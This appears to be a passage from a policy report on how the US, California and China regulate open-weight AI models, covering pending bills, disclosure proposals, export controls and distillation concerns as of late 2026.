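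The threshold probably excludes every open-weight model released so far. Training Llama 3.1-405B took less than half of 10^26 FLOP. To reach that level, Moonshot AI would have had to train Kimi K3 on about 160 trillion tokens, ten times as many as Meta used for Llama. California's law therefore matters mainly for future open-weight models. Like the EU, California asks the developer to do the assessment, and it doesn't require a state agency to approve a release.

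A federal law could replace these rules. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would require frontier developers to publish risk plans, report incidents and accept review by independent organisations. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the bill would bring the three states' frontier laws under federal control. According to *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026), one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, outlined a version on 19 November that would preserve stricter state laws, but she had not published the text a week later.

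### Proposals in autumn 2026

None of the proposals in the table is known to have become law by early December 2026.

| Proposal | Last recorded step | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of Chinese models by American companies | Under discussion in the administration, November | Developer's nationality |
| House report's 12 recommendations | Published 20 November | Developer's nationality |
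| Open-Source AI Leadership Act | Passed a House subcommittee, 1 September | Developer's nationality |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Approved by a House committee, 22 April | Foreign extraction of American models |
| Similar Senate bill, S. 5252 | Sent to committee, 5 August | Foreign extraction of American models |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | Sent to committee, October | Foreign extraction; voluntary standards |
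| FRONTIER Act | In a House committee, November | Size and capability |
| AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee, November | Training cost and revenue |

The least formal proposal is to make companies such as Airbnb state on their websites which Chinese models they use. Officials at the Treasury and the White House science office have discussed it, according to three people cited in a Reuters report published by Hindustan Times. It was unclear whether the idea had support or would become a formal rule. Airbnb replied that it runs mostly American models and uses its few Chinese ones only through approved American providers.

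Disclosure would place little burden on companies and would provide data that researchers lack, but companies can disclose only what they know. The House Homeland Security Committee and House China Select Committee point out that a developer can adapt and rename a model, then distribute it inside another product without revealing its origin. A rule that covered only models with Chinese names would miss many of these renamed models.

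The two committees' chairmen want to go much further. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, they recommend banning Chinese models from federal systems and federal contract work, removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stopping federal cybersecurity grants from paying for them. Mint reports that they also want a national programme to give American open-weight developers public computing power, shared testing facilities and lawful access to American frontier models for training.

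The chairmen compare Chinese models to the Huawei and ZTE equipment that American phone networks bought because it was cheap, and that Congress later created a $5 billion programme to remove. The comparison is persuasive about the difficulty of replacement, since DoorDash expected to need six months to replace a single model. It is weaker about control, because a manufacturer may keep servicing and updating network equipment, whereas a company can run downloaded weights on a machine with no connection to the developer. The weights could still contain hidden flaws or biases, which is a reason to test them carefully whatever their origin.

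The Open-Source AI Leadership Act would have the Commerce Department look for obstacles to the use of American open models and publish assessments of models from "foreign adversaries", covering censorship, data security and help with weapons, according to the Office of Rep. Gabe Evans' *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026). It would impose no restrictions. The bill supports only models that "U.S. persons" develop and make available. It is unclear how that would apply to an American company's fine-tuned version of a Chinese model such as Qwen, and most new derivatives are now based on Chinese models.

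Bills on distillation target how a developer trained a model. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act is aimed at foreign adversaries that extract key technical features of closed American models. Its text distinguishes "model extraction attacks" from legitimate research methods (U.S. Congress). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version a week after the bill's introduction (Congress Docket, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026). In mid-November, Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) was still urging Congress to pass the bill. PolicySoup's *S. 5252 (119th)* (2026) lists the Senate bill as awaiting action by the banking committee.

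The AI Cyber Defense Act is milder. It would have NIST work with companies to define distillation attacks and publish voluntary advice on preventing them, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*.

The administration could act without a new law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that it might sanction Chinese companies found to have stolen intellectual property through distillation. By mid-October, the administration had not added any Chinese companies for distillation to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology (Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). Any such penalty would need proof, but outsiders can't see what a Chinese developer trained its model on.

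The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut down systems that cost more than $100 million to train and earned at least $500 million from outside customers in the previous year. Its main tests don't mention nationality. A developer can't shut down other people's copies of a model, so the rule might amount to a ban on publishing the weights of covered models. This is unlikely to affect a new release, because it has no sales from the previous year.

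Bills that Congress doesn't pass before the new session in January 2027 will lapse. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers, so the two Republican chairmen will lose their posts. The chairmen's recommendations might survive, since distrust of Chinese technology is common in both parties, but the new majority will decide which to take up.

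### What export controls can still reach

Export controls require a company to get a licence before it sends certain goods or technology abroad. They can be very effective at restricting access to a hosted model. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, including foreigners inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all customers (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The legal basis for treating access to a hosted model as an export is open to question.

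An order like that would have had no such effect on Kimi K3, because people already have the file and can run it without any further transfer from the developer. American export rules also generally don't cover information that is already public. *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains that the Biden administration followed this principle in January 2025, when it controlled the weights of some closed models but excluded published weights. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

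Khawam argues that controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The earliest is before publication, when the government could in principle take the severe step of requiring American developers to get a licence. Just Security argues that developers would have to check their users' identities, which would destroy open access, and that export controls do little about domestic misuse. Export controls would also leave Chinese developers free to publish.

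Chips are a more promising target, because developers need them to train new models and hosts need them to run large ones. In November 2026 the Commerce Department announced a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips remotely through data centres abroad. Such rules may slow the development of later models, but the effect is uncertain because DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have nearly matched closed rivals with far less computing power.

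Governments can also put pressure on hosts. Lawfare reports that the American debate has included making companies liable for hosting Chinese models. This would be domestic regulation rather than an export control, and it would work best for models as large as Kimi K3, which few people can run themselves. It would not affect a criminal running a small model on a laptop.

Sanctions on the developer are the weakest tool against open weights. The Commerce Department has put Zhipu, now called Z.ai, on the Entity List, which restricts what American companies can send it. The listing has not prevented Z.ai from publishing GLM-5.3 or Americans from downloading it.

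### China

China's State Council, its cabinet, made open source part of national policy in its "AI Plus" guidelines of August 2025, which support open-source communities and call for projects with international influence. The House committees see this as a plan to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. They quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe cheap exports combined with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The quotation gives their view some support, but it is the researchers' analysis, and the companies also have commercial reasons for publishing weights.

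Chinese officials present the policy as cooperation. The embassy in Washington says politicising technology will hold back global progress. *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, in the state-run newspaper Global Times, accuses the Open-Source AI Leadership Act of "blatant double standards" for promoting American open models while publicising the risks of foreign ones.

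China's binding rules apply more to services than to weights. Under its 2023 measures on generative AI, companies that offer the public in China a service capable of influencing opinion must complete a security assessment and register their algorithms. The measures exclude organisations that develop models without offering them to the public in China, so a developer that only posted weights for foreign users would seem to fall outside them. However, the large Chinese labs also run public services at home, and those services must comply.

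That could change, since Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models, according to the House committees. Such a restriction would have the same limit as an American one. Airbnb could keep running the versions of Qwen it already has, but would have to look elsewhere for a better model.
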